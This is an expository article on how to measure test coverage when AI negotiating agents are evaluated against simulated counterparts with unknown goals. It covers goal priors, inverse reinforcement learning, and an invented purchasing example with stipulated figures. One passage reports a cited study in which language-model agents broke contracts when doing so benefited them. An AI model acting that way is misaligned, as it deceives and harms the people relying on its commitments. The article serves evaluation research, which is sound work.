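# Coverage measures for testing AI against simulated counterparts with unknown goals

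## Testing an AI against counterparts whose goals are unknown

An AI system that negotiates, cooperates or competes will meet people and other AI systems whose goals its developers do not know. Developers can prepare for this by choosing a range of goals that a stranger might have, building a simulated partner or opponent for each one, letting the AI interact with them, and recording where it does badly. A coverage measure quantifies how much of that range the tests have reached. Software engineers have used such measures for decades, but a program's code is finite, and nobody can list every goal a stranger might have. It is unclear how much a coverage figure means when the evaluator has inferred the range of goals from the behaviour of people the AI will not meet again.

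Evaluators call the AI they are examining the *system under test*. A *counterpart* is any person or AI that the system interacts with, and in a test the counterpart is a simulation.

Purchasing is one area where the problem has become practical. Companies already let AI agents negotiate supplier contracts, according to the PYMNTS trade-press report *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded personal belongings for 69 employees and struck 186 deals, with no human approving the terms. Every counterpart was another Claude model acting for a colleague. One employee asked for a soft approach so as not to look like a haggler, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The deals are therefore little evidence of how the same agents would fare against a supplier who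 had learned to exploit them.

### Why the counterparts are simulated

Developers could test the system with real people. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, tried this with Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, and found human play so noisy and varied that only huge samples would have given a clear signal. Even a larger study, if kept to a reasonable size, would miss most of the unusual partners that a product with enough users will eventually encounter. Release also changes how people behave. For example, sellers who discover that buyers now use software to negotiate will start to bargain differently, so even a perfect sample of today's users would not represent next year's.

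A system's training partners cannot stand in for unknown counterparts in a test. Researchers in *ad hoc teamwork* study agents that must work with strangers without agreeing on any conventions first. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, report that agents trained together often work well with each other but poorly with anyone else. Much of the method for testing against strangers comes from this field, but the field assumes that all the agents share an objective and that any private aims they have do not conflict with it. That assumption fails when, for example, the counterpart is a seller who wants a higher price.

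### The steps of a test

1. The evaluator chooses a *goal prior*, the probability distribution from which the counterparts' goals will come. A *goal* is what a counterpart tries to achieve. It can take the form of a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, or of a description in words. Some evaluators write the prior by hand and others infer it from records of past behaviour.
2. The evaluator draws goals from the prior.
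3. The evaluator turns each goal into a counterpart that can act, by giving it a *policy*: a rule that takes the current situation and the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each possible action.
4. The system under test interacts with each counterpart, usually several times, since chance plays a part on both sides.
5. The evaluator scores the failures.
6. The evaluator states the coverage: what the tests reached, and out of what.

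Counterparts with the same goal can behave differently. If two sellers both want the highest price, one may bluff while the other patiently repeats the same offer, and a system that handles the bluffer may still give in to the patient seller.

The prior also determines which goals can be drawn. Its *support* is the set of goals to which it gives more than zero probability. Goals outside the support are never drawn, and even a goal within it can be so improbable that a test of ordinary size never includes it.

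*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows nearly this sequence for bargaining over a single price. For each negotiation, its simulator draws the counterpart's reservation price (the worst price it will accept), its urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. A fixed rule turns these traits into offers and messages. The rule has six versions, which differ in how strongly the counterpart reacts to the agent's latest moves and whether its messages reveal its stance, among other things. Counterparts with the same reservation price can therefore behave very differently. Each of 13 language-model agents went through the same 1,800 negotiations. Because the evaluators know the hidden traits and the rule, they can trace a bad result to the agent, which they could not do if the counterpart were another language model with unspecified preferences.

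To score a test, an evaluator must define *failure*. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, which covers machines such as cars and aircraft, define it as any violation of a stated specification. The evaluator must still write that specification, and in negotiation the choice greatly affects the result. In the simulated supply-contract talks of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models reached agreement 98.4% of the time when the buyer moved first. Once the cost of delay is included, though, they achieved only 66.7% of the value of an ideal deal, compared with 100% for a theoretical benchmark of rational bargainers. An evaluator who counted only broken-off talks as failures would have found almost none. Zhang and colleagues include negotiations in which no price can suit both sides, and they count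 agreement in those cases as a mistake.

Staying within a budget is a cleaner criterion. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a buyer agent facing a seller with a desperate, "begging" persona exceeded its budget at a rate of 7.81% before training and 0.20% after. The improvement is large, but it concerns one persona and doesn't show how the agent would handle threats.

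Evaluators who don't choose a goal prior still use one implicitly. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, follows common practice by weighting all test partners equally, so the final score is a plain average. If two partners in the set are nearly identical, that kind of partner counts twice, however rare it is in the world. Until now, researchers have mostly designed their own test partners, with limited checks on how diverse they are.

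### A purchasing agent and its sellers

An invented example makes the later arithmetic easier to follow. A company uses an AI purchasing agent, which negotiates with sellers. Each seller values its own profit plus α times the agent's profit:

U = (seller's profit) + α × (agent's profit)

The agent's profit here is what the company gains from the deal. A seller with a positive α is cooperative, and one with an α of zero cares only about its own profit. A seller with a negative α is spiteful. At α = −0.8, for example, it would give up as much as 80 cents of its own profit to reduce the agent's profit by a dollar.

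Suppose an item costs the seller $60 to supply and is worth $100 to the company. At a price of $75, the seller gains $15 and the company gains $25. A self-interested seller values this deal at 15 and accepts. A seller with α = −0.8 values it at 15 − 0.8 × 25 = −5 and refuses any price below about $78. This seller also has a reason to look for terms that hurt the company, even when they bring the seller no money, because a clause that costs the company $10 is worth 8 to the seller.

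The agent fails when it signs a deal that leaves the company worse off than signing no deal. The company's past records suggest the following mix of sellers.

| Kind of seller | α | Share of sellers | Deals in which the agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | above 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Self-interested | about 0 | 70% | 1% |
| Mildly spiteful | below 0, down to −0.6 | 4.9% | 5% |
| Strongly spiteful | below −0.6 | 0.1% | 40% |

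These are stipulated numbers. Nobody measured them, and they are no evidence about real sellers or real purchasing agents.

### What the evaluator counts

The word "coverage" comes from software testing, where it means the percentage of a program's code that ran during the tests. The first published reference to it dates from 1963. The percentage depends on whether one counts lines, branches or some other unit. For example, a program might subtract a discount if an order exceeds $100 and then print the total. A single test with an order of $150 runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. But it follows only one of the two branches, the one where the discount applies, so branch coverage is 50%.

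Lines and branches at least have a known total. Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separates exact coverage, where 100% means that the tests are complete, from "pseudo-coverage", where more is better but no exact upper limit exists. Tests of AI agents often fall into the pseudo-coverage group. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing such agents, has a natural total for the tools an agent can use and the paths it can take through a workflow. It has none for the states an agent can be in, since those include free text. The framework therefore groups the states into coarser classes and converts the number n of distinct classes observed into a score:

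coverage = 1 − e^(−n/λ)

Here λ is the number of classes the evaluator expects for that sort of agent. Observing exactly λ classes gives 63%. An evaluator who expected half as many would report 86% from the same tests.

Before doing any of this arithmetic for counterparts, the evaluator must decide what to count. The options include the counterparts' goals, their behaviours, and the responses they require from the system under test. These counts can differ greatly. An evaluator could give the purchasing agent a thousand sellers, each with a slightly different positive α, and report a thousand goals. If all the sellers open with the same offer and concede at the same pace, the agent has faced only one behaviour. If some bargain in different styles, but the right reply to every seller is to accept any price under $80, the agent has still had to produce only one response.

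Varied behaviour can also be easy to produce. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) compares agents in a traffic simulation by the range of situations they produce. Agents that acted at random scored highly because they did something different on each run. A simulated seller that named random prices would also score highly on a count of distinct behaviours, but the company would learn little from it about the sellers it is likely to meet.

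### How often, whether at all, and in what ways

A company about to release its purchasing agent might want to know how often the agent will fail in use. Corso and colleagues call this failure probability estimation. The evaluator multiplies the failure rate for each kind of counterpart by that kind's share and adds up the results. With the stipulated numbers:

0.25 × 0 + 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.049 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.40 = 0.00985

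The agent fails in just under 1% of deals. This is a forecast only if the shares match the *deployment distribution*, meaning how often the agent will meet each kind of seller in deployment. Self-interested sellers cause 71% of the failures and strongly spiteful sellers about 4%, so a developer who cared only about the total would focus on the self-interested ones. But in a million deals, strongly spiteful sellers would still cause about 400 failures.

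An evaluator may also want to know whether any counterpart can make the system fail. This task, known as falsification, is a search for a single failing case, however rare. The search needs limits on what the counterpart may do. Knott and colleagues point out that an adversary with full control of the second cook in Overcooked could just stand at the delivery counter, and no partner could then score. The purchasing example does not have this problem because the agent can always decline a deal, so it could have avoided every failure.

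The purchasing agent example also shows that knowing only that a failure exists tells an evaluator little. An evaluator who simulated only self-interested sellers would find a failure in about a hundred deals and could stop there without simulating a spiteful one. Similarly, automated searches tend to settle on one failure, often the most likely or most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

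A developer fixing an AI system needs to know which kinds of failure exist. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of AI agents bargaining in consumer markets, found two kinds in its buyer agents that arise under nearly opposite conditions. Buyers with generous budgets tended to overpay by accepting the first price below their limit. Weaker models on tight budgets kept pressing for reductions after the seller had stated a minimum price, and the talks deadlocked. A developer who tested only generous budgets would have found the overpaying but missed the deadlocks.

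A test that works well for forecasting can work poorly for this purpose. If the company simulates one deal with each of 1,000 sellers, with the same mix of sellers as in its records, it gets a reasonable estimate of the overall failure rate. But on average only one of the 1,000 will be strongly spiteful, and in about two out of three such tests the agent will never fail with a strongly spiteful seller.

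## Where the distribution of goals comes from

The shares of sellers in the purchasing example came from the company's records. Such records contain offers, refusals and signed contracts, but not a seller's α, so an evaluator has to infer the sellers' goals from them. A goal prior estimated this way is an *inferred prior*. Evaluators can also ask a language model to extract goals from conversations, build a population from surveys and census data, or simply declare a family of goals.

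### Working back from behaviour to goals

The standard method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem to computer science in 2000, but economists were already estimating people's preferences from their repeated choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that a standard economic model of such choices and a widely used form of inverse reinforcement learning are the same model.

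With a finite list of goals, the method has four steps.

1. The evaluator lists the candidate goals and gives each one a prior probability, p(goal).
2. For each goal, the evaluator works out how probable the recorded behaviour would be if the counterpart had that goal. This is the likelihood, p(behaviour | goal).
3. The evaluator multiplies each goal's prior by its likelihood.
4. The evaluator divides the products by their sum, so that they add up to one. The results are the posterior probabilities.

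In symbols:

p(goal | behaviour) ∝ p(behaviour | goal) × p(goal)

The likelihood requires a theory of how someone with a given goal acts. If the theory were that people always choose what is best for them, a single slip would rule out a person's true goal. Most researchers therefore assume that people are *noisily rational*: they usually choose the better options but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of choosing option c is

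p(c | goal) = exp(β × U(c)) / Σ exp(β × U(c′))

where U(c) is the option's value under the goal and the sum runs over every available option c′. When β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows the person becomes more and more likely to take the best option. Kang derives the formula in two ways. In one, each option carries a random private bonus that the observer cannot see, and the person takes the option with the highest total. In the other there is no bonus, but the person gains something from keeping their choices varied. Both accounts predict exactly the same behaviour, so no record of choices can show which is right.

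Suppose the purchasing agent makes a final offer of $73 for the item that costs the seller $60 and is worth $100 to the company. The seller would gain $13 and the company $27. A self-interested seller values this deal at 13, while a spiteful seller with α = −0.8 values it at 13 − 0.8 × 27 = −8.6. Refusing is worth zero to either seller. With β set at 1/6 per dollar, the formula gives a probability of refusing of about 0.1 for the self-interested seller and about 0.8 for the spiteful one.

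Leaving cooperative sellers aside, the evaluator starts with a prior of 5% for spite and 95% for self-interest. The seller refuses, so

p(spiteful | refusal) = (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.040 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

A spiteful seller is eight times as likely to refuse as a self-interested one, but self-interested sellers are so much more common that a seller who refuses once is still more likely to be self-interested. If the seller refuses the same offer again, and the noise in the two decisions is independent, the probability of spite rises to 77%. If the seller had accepted the first time, the probability of spite would have fallen to about 1%.

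Suppose the evaluator had given spite a prior of zero. The numerator is then 0.8 × 0, which stays at zero after any number of refusals. The probability that a self-interested seller would refuse ten times in a row is one in ten billion, yet the posterior for self-interest would remain 100% because the evaluator has allowed no other explanation. The evaluator might notice how improbable the record is and suspect that a goal is missing, but the calculation cannot add one, so spite stays outside the support.

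The formula's denominator can also change the answer a great deal. A cooperative seller with α = 1 values the $73 deal at 13 + 27 = 40. Both this seller and a self-interested one accept the deal at least 90% of the time, so an acceptance favours the cooperative goal by only about 1.1 to 1. Comparing only the numerators, exp(β × U), would give a ratio of 90 to 1. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that one established imitation method makes systematic errors because it omits a term of this kind, which corrects for how easily each goal earns reward.

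Some behaviour carries almost no information about goals. If the company had offered $90, both the self-interested and the spiteful seller would nearly always have accepted, and an acceptance would have lowered the probability of spite only from 5% to 4.9%. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a cooking task with up to 30 meals, many of which begin with the same steps. The robot starts with equal probabilities for all the goals. For each goal it has a bank of policies, such as different orders of adding ingredients, and it averages the likelihood over them. It also steers the person towards moments when different goals call for different next actions. It identified goals earlier and more accurately than methods without such steering. A company that works from old records can't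 steer anyone, so if its buyers always paid generously, the records contain hardly any evidence about spite.

### Different goals behind the same behaviour

More records do not always help, because several goals may fit all of them equally well. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons. A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal. Rescaling a reward does not change which behaviour is best. Finally, the observed behaviour may be optimal under two quite different rewards.

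Rescaling is also a problem for noisily rational counterparts. The goal and β enter the choice formula only as a product, so doubling a counterpart's utilities and halving its β leaves its behavior unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that assuming the wrong noise level amounts to inferring a rescaled reward.

In purchasing, this can hide spite completely. A self-interested seller whose item really costs about $78 to supply has the same lowest acceptable price as the seller with α = −0.8. Their utilities are

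- spiteful seller: 1.8 × (price − 77.78)
- self-interested seller with the higher cost: price − 77.78

The factor of 1.8 could equally come from a difference in β. If the evaluator knows neither the seller's costs nor β, no number of price offers will distinguish a spiteful seller from one with high costs. Once the contract included terms other than price, the spiteful seller would push for clauses that hurt the company, which the high-cost seller would have no reason to do. An evaluator who attributed every refusal to high costs would leave spiteful sellers out of the test, though they are the most likely to make the agent fail.

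Economists often make the answer unique by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in advance. In the example, the anchor is refusal, with a reward of zero. But refusing is worth more than zero to a seller with another buyer waiting, and an evaluator who assumes zero would mistake that seller's good alternatives for spite.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the general problem of ambiguity in inferring rewards from behaviour. For noisily rational behaviour, the ambiguity is small as long as the inferred reward is used in the environment where the behaviour took place. In a new environment, the inferred reward may no longer lead to the right behaviour. This matters for testing because an evaluator wants to use sellers' behaviour towards human buyers to predict how they will treat an AI buyer.

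They also study mistakes about how actions lead to outcomes and about the discount rate, which determines how much less a future gain counts than a present one. They measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A mistake of either kind, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, a distance at which the two have almost nothing in common. This is a worst case and doesn't show how large the error typically is, but an evaluator still can't assume that a nearly correct model of sellers gives nearly correct goals.

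An observer may also not know what an AI counterpart believes about its surroundings. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible given that uncertainty, instead of settling on one explanation. An evaluator could likewise simulate every goal that fits the records, including those that seem unlikely.

### Mistakes about options and rationality

The choice formula compares what a person did with what they could have done, and the evaluator has to guess the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper makes it the only one they notice. An observer who assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

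Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulated grid worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best path from one set of options, while a robot inferred the person's reward on the assumption that they had chosen from another. The median loss from the mistake was zero. The average loss was highest, at 2.06, when the best path was one that only the robot had considered and the person also had options unknown to the robot. It was 0.23 when the robot knew all the person's options but imagined some extra ones. In one case the person wanted a short path that avoided lava, but had only two bad paths and took the slightly better one. All the alternatives that the robot imagined were shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted a long walk through lava.

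A sales clerk without the authority to go below $80 presents the same problem. The clerk has to refuse an offer of $73, but an evaluator who thinks the clerk was free to accept will count the refusal as evidence of spite. Freedman and colleagues suggest that when in doubt it may be safer to assume too many options than too few. That advice would not help here because the evaluator has already assumed an option the clerk doesn't have. The evaluator could correct this mistake by asking the seller about the clerk's authority.

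Evaluators can also be wrong about how people choose. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, excessive optimism and loss aversion. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so they could not have checked their inferences against it. Treating a biased person as merely noisy produced such poor inferences that keeping the prior could be better. For the company, a prior written by hand could therefore be more accurate than one inferred from thousands of records with the wrong model of how sellers choose.

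The same experiments give some reason for optimism, because knowing the type of bias was often enough, even without knowing its strength. A bias could even make people's preferences easier to infer. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whatever speed they preferred, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about that preference. Short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, so an observer who knew they were short-sighted could infer their preference. In purchasing, a seller under pressure to meet a quarterly target might accept $62 and look cooperative. An evaluator who knows about the pressure can allow for it, even without knowing how strong it is.

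The assumed amount of noise also matters. If the evaluator had set β at 1/12 instead of 1/6, the probabilities of refusing $73 would have been about 0.67 for the spiteful seller and 0.25 for the self-interested one. A single refusal would then have raised the probability of spite to 12% rather than 30%.

### From individual sellers to a population

The 30% in the example is the probability the evaluator assigns to one seller being spiteful, not the share of sellers who are spiteful. A goal prior for testing has to describe the spread of goals among all sellers. Working out a posterior for each seller and averaging them gives the wrong distribution, however many sellers the company adds.

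Suppose that 20% of sellers are in fact spiteful, and the evaluator assumes 5%. The company makes each seller one offer of $73. Spiteful sellers refuse with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.1, so 24% of sellers refuse:

0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.24

Each seller who refuses gets a posterior of 29.6% for spite, and each seller who accepts gets 1.2%. The average is

0.24 × 0.296 + 0.76 × 0.012 ≈ 0.08

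The evaluator reports 8%, much closer to the assumed 5% than to the true 20%. Each seller's single answer is weak evidence, so each posterior stays close to the prior, and averaging the posteriors does not remove the prior's influence. In this example the average is at least 4% even if no seller is spiteful, and at most 24% even if all of them are.

Astronomers have met the same error in estimating how far away galaxies are. They infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light, but the usual brightness measurements leave each redshift uncertain. Malz (2021), in *How not to obtain the redshift distribution from probabilistic redshift estimates*, shows that averaging the individual redshift distributions gives the right answer only if the data are perfectly informative or the prior is already perfect. The same is true of the purchasing example. With a prior of 20%,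 the average would have been exactly 20%, but an evaluator who knew the right prior would not need to estimate it.

The remedy is to estimate the population's distribution directly. In the example, if a share x of sellers is spiteful, the expected share of refusals is 0.1 + 0.7x. Setting this equal to the observed 24% gives x = 20%. With enough sellers, this works from one weak observation of each, even though nobody can say with confidence which of them are spiteful.

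An evaluator who has only the individual posteriors can still correct them. Hogg, Myers and Bovy (2010), in *Inferring the eccentricity distribution*, developed the method for the orbits of planets and double stars, whose measured shapes tend to look more elongated than they really are. Applied to sellers, it takes K goals g₁, g₂, … from each seller's posterior and scores a proposed population distribution f by

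score(f) = Π over sellers [ (1/K) × Σ f(gₖ) / p₀(gₖ) ]

where p₀ is the prior behind the individual posteriors. Dividing by p₀ removes its influence, and the evaluator chooses the f with the highest score. The original prior must have given some probability to every goal that might occur in the population. If p₀ gave spite zero, the posteriors contain no spiteful goals to reweight.

None of this corrects for sellers who are missing from the records. Suppose that 5% of all sellers are spiteful, but only a fifth of these ever dealt with the company, perhaps because its human buyers had a reputation for walking away. If every other seller is in the records, even a flawless population estimate will put the spiteful share at about 1%. If no spiteful seller ever dealt with the company, the estimate will be zero. A company that files only signed contracts also loses the refusals that would have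 pointed to spite. Sellers who had stayed away may start dealing with the company once an AI agent takes over the buying.

### Conversations, surveys and censuses

Negotiations often leave transcripts as well as prices. A language model can read each transcript, write a short description of what the seller wanted, such as "close the deal before the end of the quarter", and group similar descriptions for the evaluator to count. This captures goals that nobody thought to list in advance. But the model is still inferring goals from behaviour, and the evaluator can't inspect or correct its implicit prior and likelihood. If the evaluator uses the counts as the goal prior, the result omits any uncertainty about what each seller wanted.

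People's statements are also an incomplete guide to what they want. Ghose and colleagues point out that a person who asks for oatmeal hasn't said whether to make it with milk or water, or which toppings to prepare. A seller who hopes to harm the buyer has reason to hide it. Simulated users based on such statements may also behave differently from real ones.

Surveys and censuses describe people who may never have dealt with the system. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) use them in *MetaPersona* to build simulated populations for social research. They collected 11,638 studies of human subjects and used a language model to extract the variables each study measured and the links it reported between them. For a new question, their software retrieves relevant studies and selects a few psychological attributes that matter for the answer. It then draws people from census or survey records and gives each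 person values for those attributes that fit their demographics. Drawing whole census records preserves real combinations of age, education and income, which would be lost if the software drew each variable separately.

Much of the content of these priors, which Ye and colleagues call empirical, comes from the language model. The software reads only titles and abstracts, which seldom report full distributions, so the model supplies the general shape of each distribution. Most abstracts report only the direction of a relationship, and in those cases the model also supplies its strength.

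Comparisons of the simulated people with real survey respondents on three topics gave mixed results. When GPT-5.2 played the respondents, one measure of the gap between the simulated and real distributions of scores for recognising false headlines fell from 0.248 with demographics alone to 0.118 with more detailed descriptions. On attitudes to income redistribution, the same model did no better with the more detailed descriptions than with simpler ones.

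To use this for the purchasing agent, an evaluator would need a list of the sellers' demographic traits to draw from. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some populations have no such list, and AI sellers have no demographic traits. The evaluator would also have to turn attributes into goals, because knowing that a seller is distrustful is not enough to know how much profit the seller would give up to hurt a buyer.

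### Goals that the designer chooses

A designer can declare which goals are possible instead of inferring them. ZSC-Eval, a benchmark for cooperation with unfamiliar partners, builds its partners from a declared family of rewards. For sellers, the designer might declare every α from −1 to 0. This family can include kinds of seller that appear in no record, but the designer still has to decide how often to draw each kind.

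The result of drawing goals evenly depends on which quantity the designer spreads evenly, so an even draw is not neutral. If the designer spreads α evenly from −1 to 0, 40% of the sellers are strongly spiteful, with α below −0.6. Over that range, the lowest price the seller will accept falls from $80 to $60. If the designer spreads that price evenly instead, only 25% are strongly spiteful. In the company's records, the figure was 0.1%.

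In a laboratory, the experimenter can assign goals to real people. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone. For each other colour, each player drew a private value uniformly between $0.10 and $1.00. The players knew this range but not one another's values. Each player earned a bonus equal to how much their chips gained in value in one of their two games. The experimenters therefore knew every player's monetary incentive and the distribution it came from.

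Even so, the incentives did not fully explain how people behaved. The players were anonymous strangers with little reason to worry about their reputation, yet they tended to propose trades of roughly equal numbers of chips, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. Some proposals would have left the proposer no better off, or worse off. The players seem to have had goals that the experimenters had not assigned.

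Qian and colleagues also ran the game with programmed players that started from the true distribution of values and assumed that everyone accepts any profitable trade. After each trade or refusal, these players discarded every valuation that conflicted with what they had seen. This worked because they played only against copies of themselves. They captured 74–80% of the largest possible total gain, compared with 59% for people in the three-colour version.

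Against people, the same rule could eliminate the true value. Suppose someone values red chips at $0.90 and turns down six red chips for ten green ones because the offer looks unfair, even though the trade would have earned them $0.40. A programmed player would conclude that red chips are worth at most about $0.83 to this person, and would give the true value a probability of zero for the rest of the game.

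## How a sampled goal becomes a simulated counterpart

A goal drawn from the prior does not specify how the counterpart behaves. An evaluator who knows that a seller has α = −0.8 can work out which deals it prefers, but not what price it opens with, how it answers a refusal, or whether it would think of hiding a costly clause in the delivery terms. The evaluator has to supply this behavior by training a policy on the goal, describing the goal to a language model, or writing a strategy by hand. Much of the counterpart's conduct therefore comes from the method rather than the goal.

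### Training a policy on the goal

To train a counterpart, the evaluator needs the goal as a reward function, a simulator of the interaction, and a practice partner. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the counterpart's policy over many rounds of practice. The main attraction of training is that the counterpart can become good at pursuing its goal. If the simulator allows contract clauses as well as prices, a seller trained on α = −0.8 may discover harmful clauses that nobody at the company had thought of.

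All this practice takes a lot of computation. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, trained players for three small cooperative games, and a single run took from 12,500 steps in the simplest game to 15 million in the most complex. A negotiation in free text has far more possible moves than any of these games.

The choice of practice partner also shapes the result. Developers often use a copy of the learner, which is called *self-play*, but this finds some solutions much more readily than others. In one of Sriraman and colleagues' experiments, two players earned the same reward whenever they chose compatible actions. The compatible actions formed four groups, of one, one, two and six actions. Most self-play policies used the largest group, because players exploring at random found it more often. When the researchers instead trained an agent with partners spread evenly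 over the four groups, its score in an equally balanced test rose by up to 40%. Every partner had the same reward, so a list of the partners' goals would not have revealed the imbalance.

A seller could also practise against the system under test. It would then learn to exploit that particular system, which helps find failures but is a poor guide to how sellers who have never dealt with that system would behave.

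### Describing the goal to a language model

Prompting is the simplest method. The evaluator writes the goal into the instructions of a general-purpose model, which then negotiates in ordinary language. The evaluator doesn't have to define a reward or train a model, but the prompted model may not act on the goal.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models negotiate car sales with ten terms, including price, colour and warranty. For each negotiation they drew random weights for how much the buyer and the seller cared about each term, which is much the same as drawing goals from a prior. Their main experiment had 400 negotiations, each with a different pair of goals. Among the 123 deals for a sedan, though, the final price was only weakly related to either side's price weight and strongly related to the first price proposed.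 Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. An evaluator who used these models as sellers would therefore have sampled hundreds of goals but seen prices that mostly reflected the first proposal. The models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025, and stronger ones may follow their goals more closely.

Selfish and hostile goals are harder still, because developers train language models to be helpful and honest. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model scored how well each performance fitted the character, starting from 5 and taking off points for inconsistencies. The averages were

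- 3.21 for moral paragons
- 3.14 for flawed but good characters
- 2.71 for egoists
- 2.62 for villains

The biggest drop comes with egoists, who put their own interests first but are not malicious. That describes 70% of the sellers in the purchasing example. The models also tended to replace subtle malice with open aggression. A simulated seller with this fault would insult the purchasing agent instead of slipping a bad clause into the contract, and an agent that coped well with the insults might still sign a contract with such a clause. The result comes from novels rather than negotiations, and these models also date from 2025, but it gives an evaluator reason to distrust a seller prompted to be spiteful until someone has checked it.

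A counterpart can also start with the right goal and lose it. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) reports that simulated users often stop following their assigned goal over a long conversation, and proposes software that tracks the user's progress towards the goal at every turn. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites earlier negotiation studies in which models changed their goals between rounds, accepted offers worse than an available alternative, and settled into similar patterns whatever the context. It attributes these faults to training that rewards fluent and agreeable text.

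The effect on a test can be large. In the purchasing example, the agent fails in 40% of deals with strongly spiteful sellers and 1% of deals with self-interested ones. If half of the supposedly spiteful sellers in fact behave like self-interested ones, the evaluator will measure

0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.205

and report a failure rate of about 20%, half the true figure. The list of goals would be exactly as it should be.

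An evaluator can catch some of this by first putting the counterpart in situations where the right choice for its goal is known. A seller with α = −0.8 and a cost of $60 should refuse any price below about $78, so the evaluator can offer it $73 a hundred times and count the refusals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared a language model's route across a grid with the best possible route, which they could calculate. They varied the grid's size, the number of obstacles and the structure of the goals. A full negotiation has no known right answer to compare against, so a seller could pass the price check and still negotiate badly in other ways.

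### Writing the strategy by hand

Instead of training or prompting the counterpart, a designer can write a rule for what it does. TERMS-Bench, described earlier, works this way. The rule draws on the designer's knowledge of how the people being simulated behave. The resulting counterpart does the same thing on every run, and anyone can inspect it.

Such rules can outperform language models. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated less valuable contracts for themselves than a simple hand-written rule for making concessions did. The models also broke contracts when doing so benefited them. A prompt forbidding this reduced breaches, but often made the contracts substantially less valuable. An evaluator who prompted a model to be an honest but self-interested seller might therefore get one that breaks its promises, whereas a hand-written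 rule would break them only if its designer had specified that.

A hand-written rule is limited to what its designer thought of. A spiteful seller written this way might refuse low prices and insist on one clause known to be harmful. If the agent proposed an unusual payment schedule, the rule would have no sensible reply, whereas a real spiteful seller would look for a way to turn the schedule against the company. The rule also may not match the sampled goal, because the designer decides what a seller with α = −0.8 would do and no calculation confirms it.

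Evaluators can combine the methods. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, agents talk in ordinary language but choose from a set of structured actions, which software can check exactly.

### What the goal leaves open

A counterpart's goal does not fully determine its behavior, even if the counterpart is perfectly competent. Two sellers with the same α will concede at different speeds if one believes the company has another supplier and the other believes the company is desperate. Sellers can also differ in skill. Fictitious Co-Play, an established method for training cooperative agents, represents differences in skill by saving copies of a partner at several stages of training, since earlier copies play worse.

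ConventionPlay concerns two further differences between partners: which *convention* a partner follows and whether it can change that convention. A convention is a shared way of doing things that lets two agents coordinate, such as driving on the right. Sriraman and colleagues kept the goal constant by giving both players the same reward. In one game, the players must pick the same action out of eight over 20 rounds. In another, they must meet at one of six landmarks, and in the third, they must build an object together by one of five manufacturing methods.

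Earlier methods mostly trained agents with partners who each stick to one convention. The agents learned to follow whatever the partner did, even when the partner could have switched to something better for both. Sriraman and colleagues added partners who can follow some conventions but not all of them. They train each of these partners by picking a few conventions and letting it practise only with others who use them. An agent that trains with both kinds of partner learns to try a better convention for a few rounds, then adopt the partner's convention if the partner doesn't switch.

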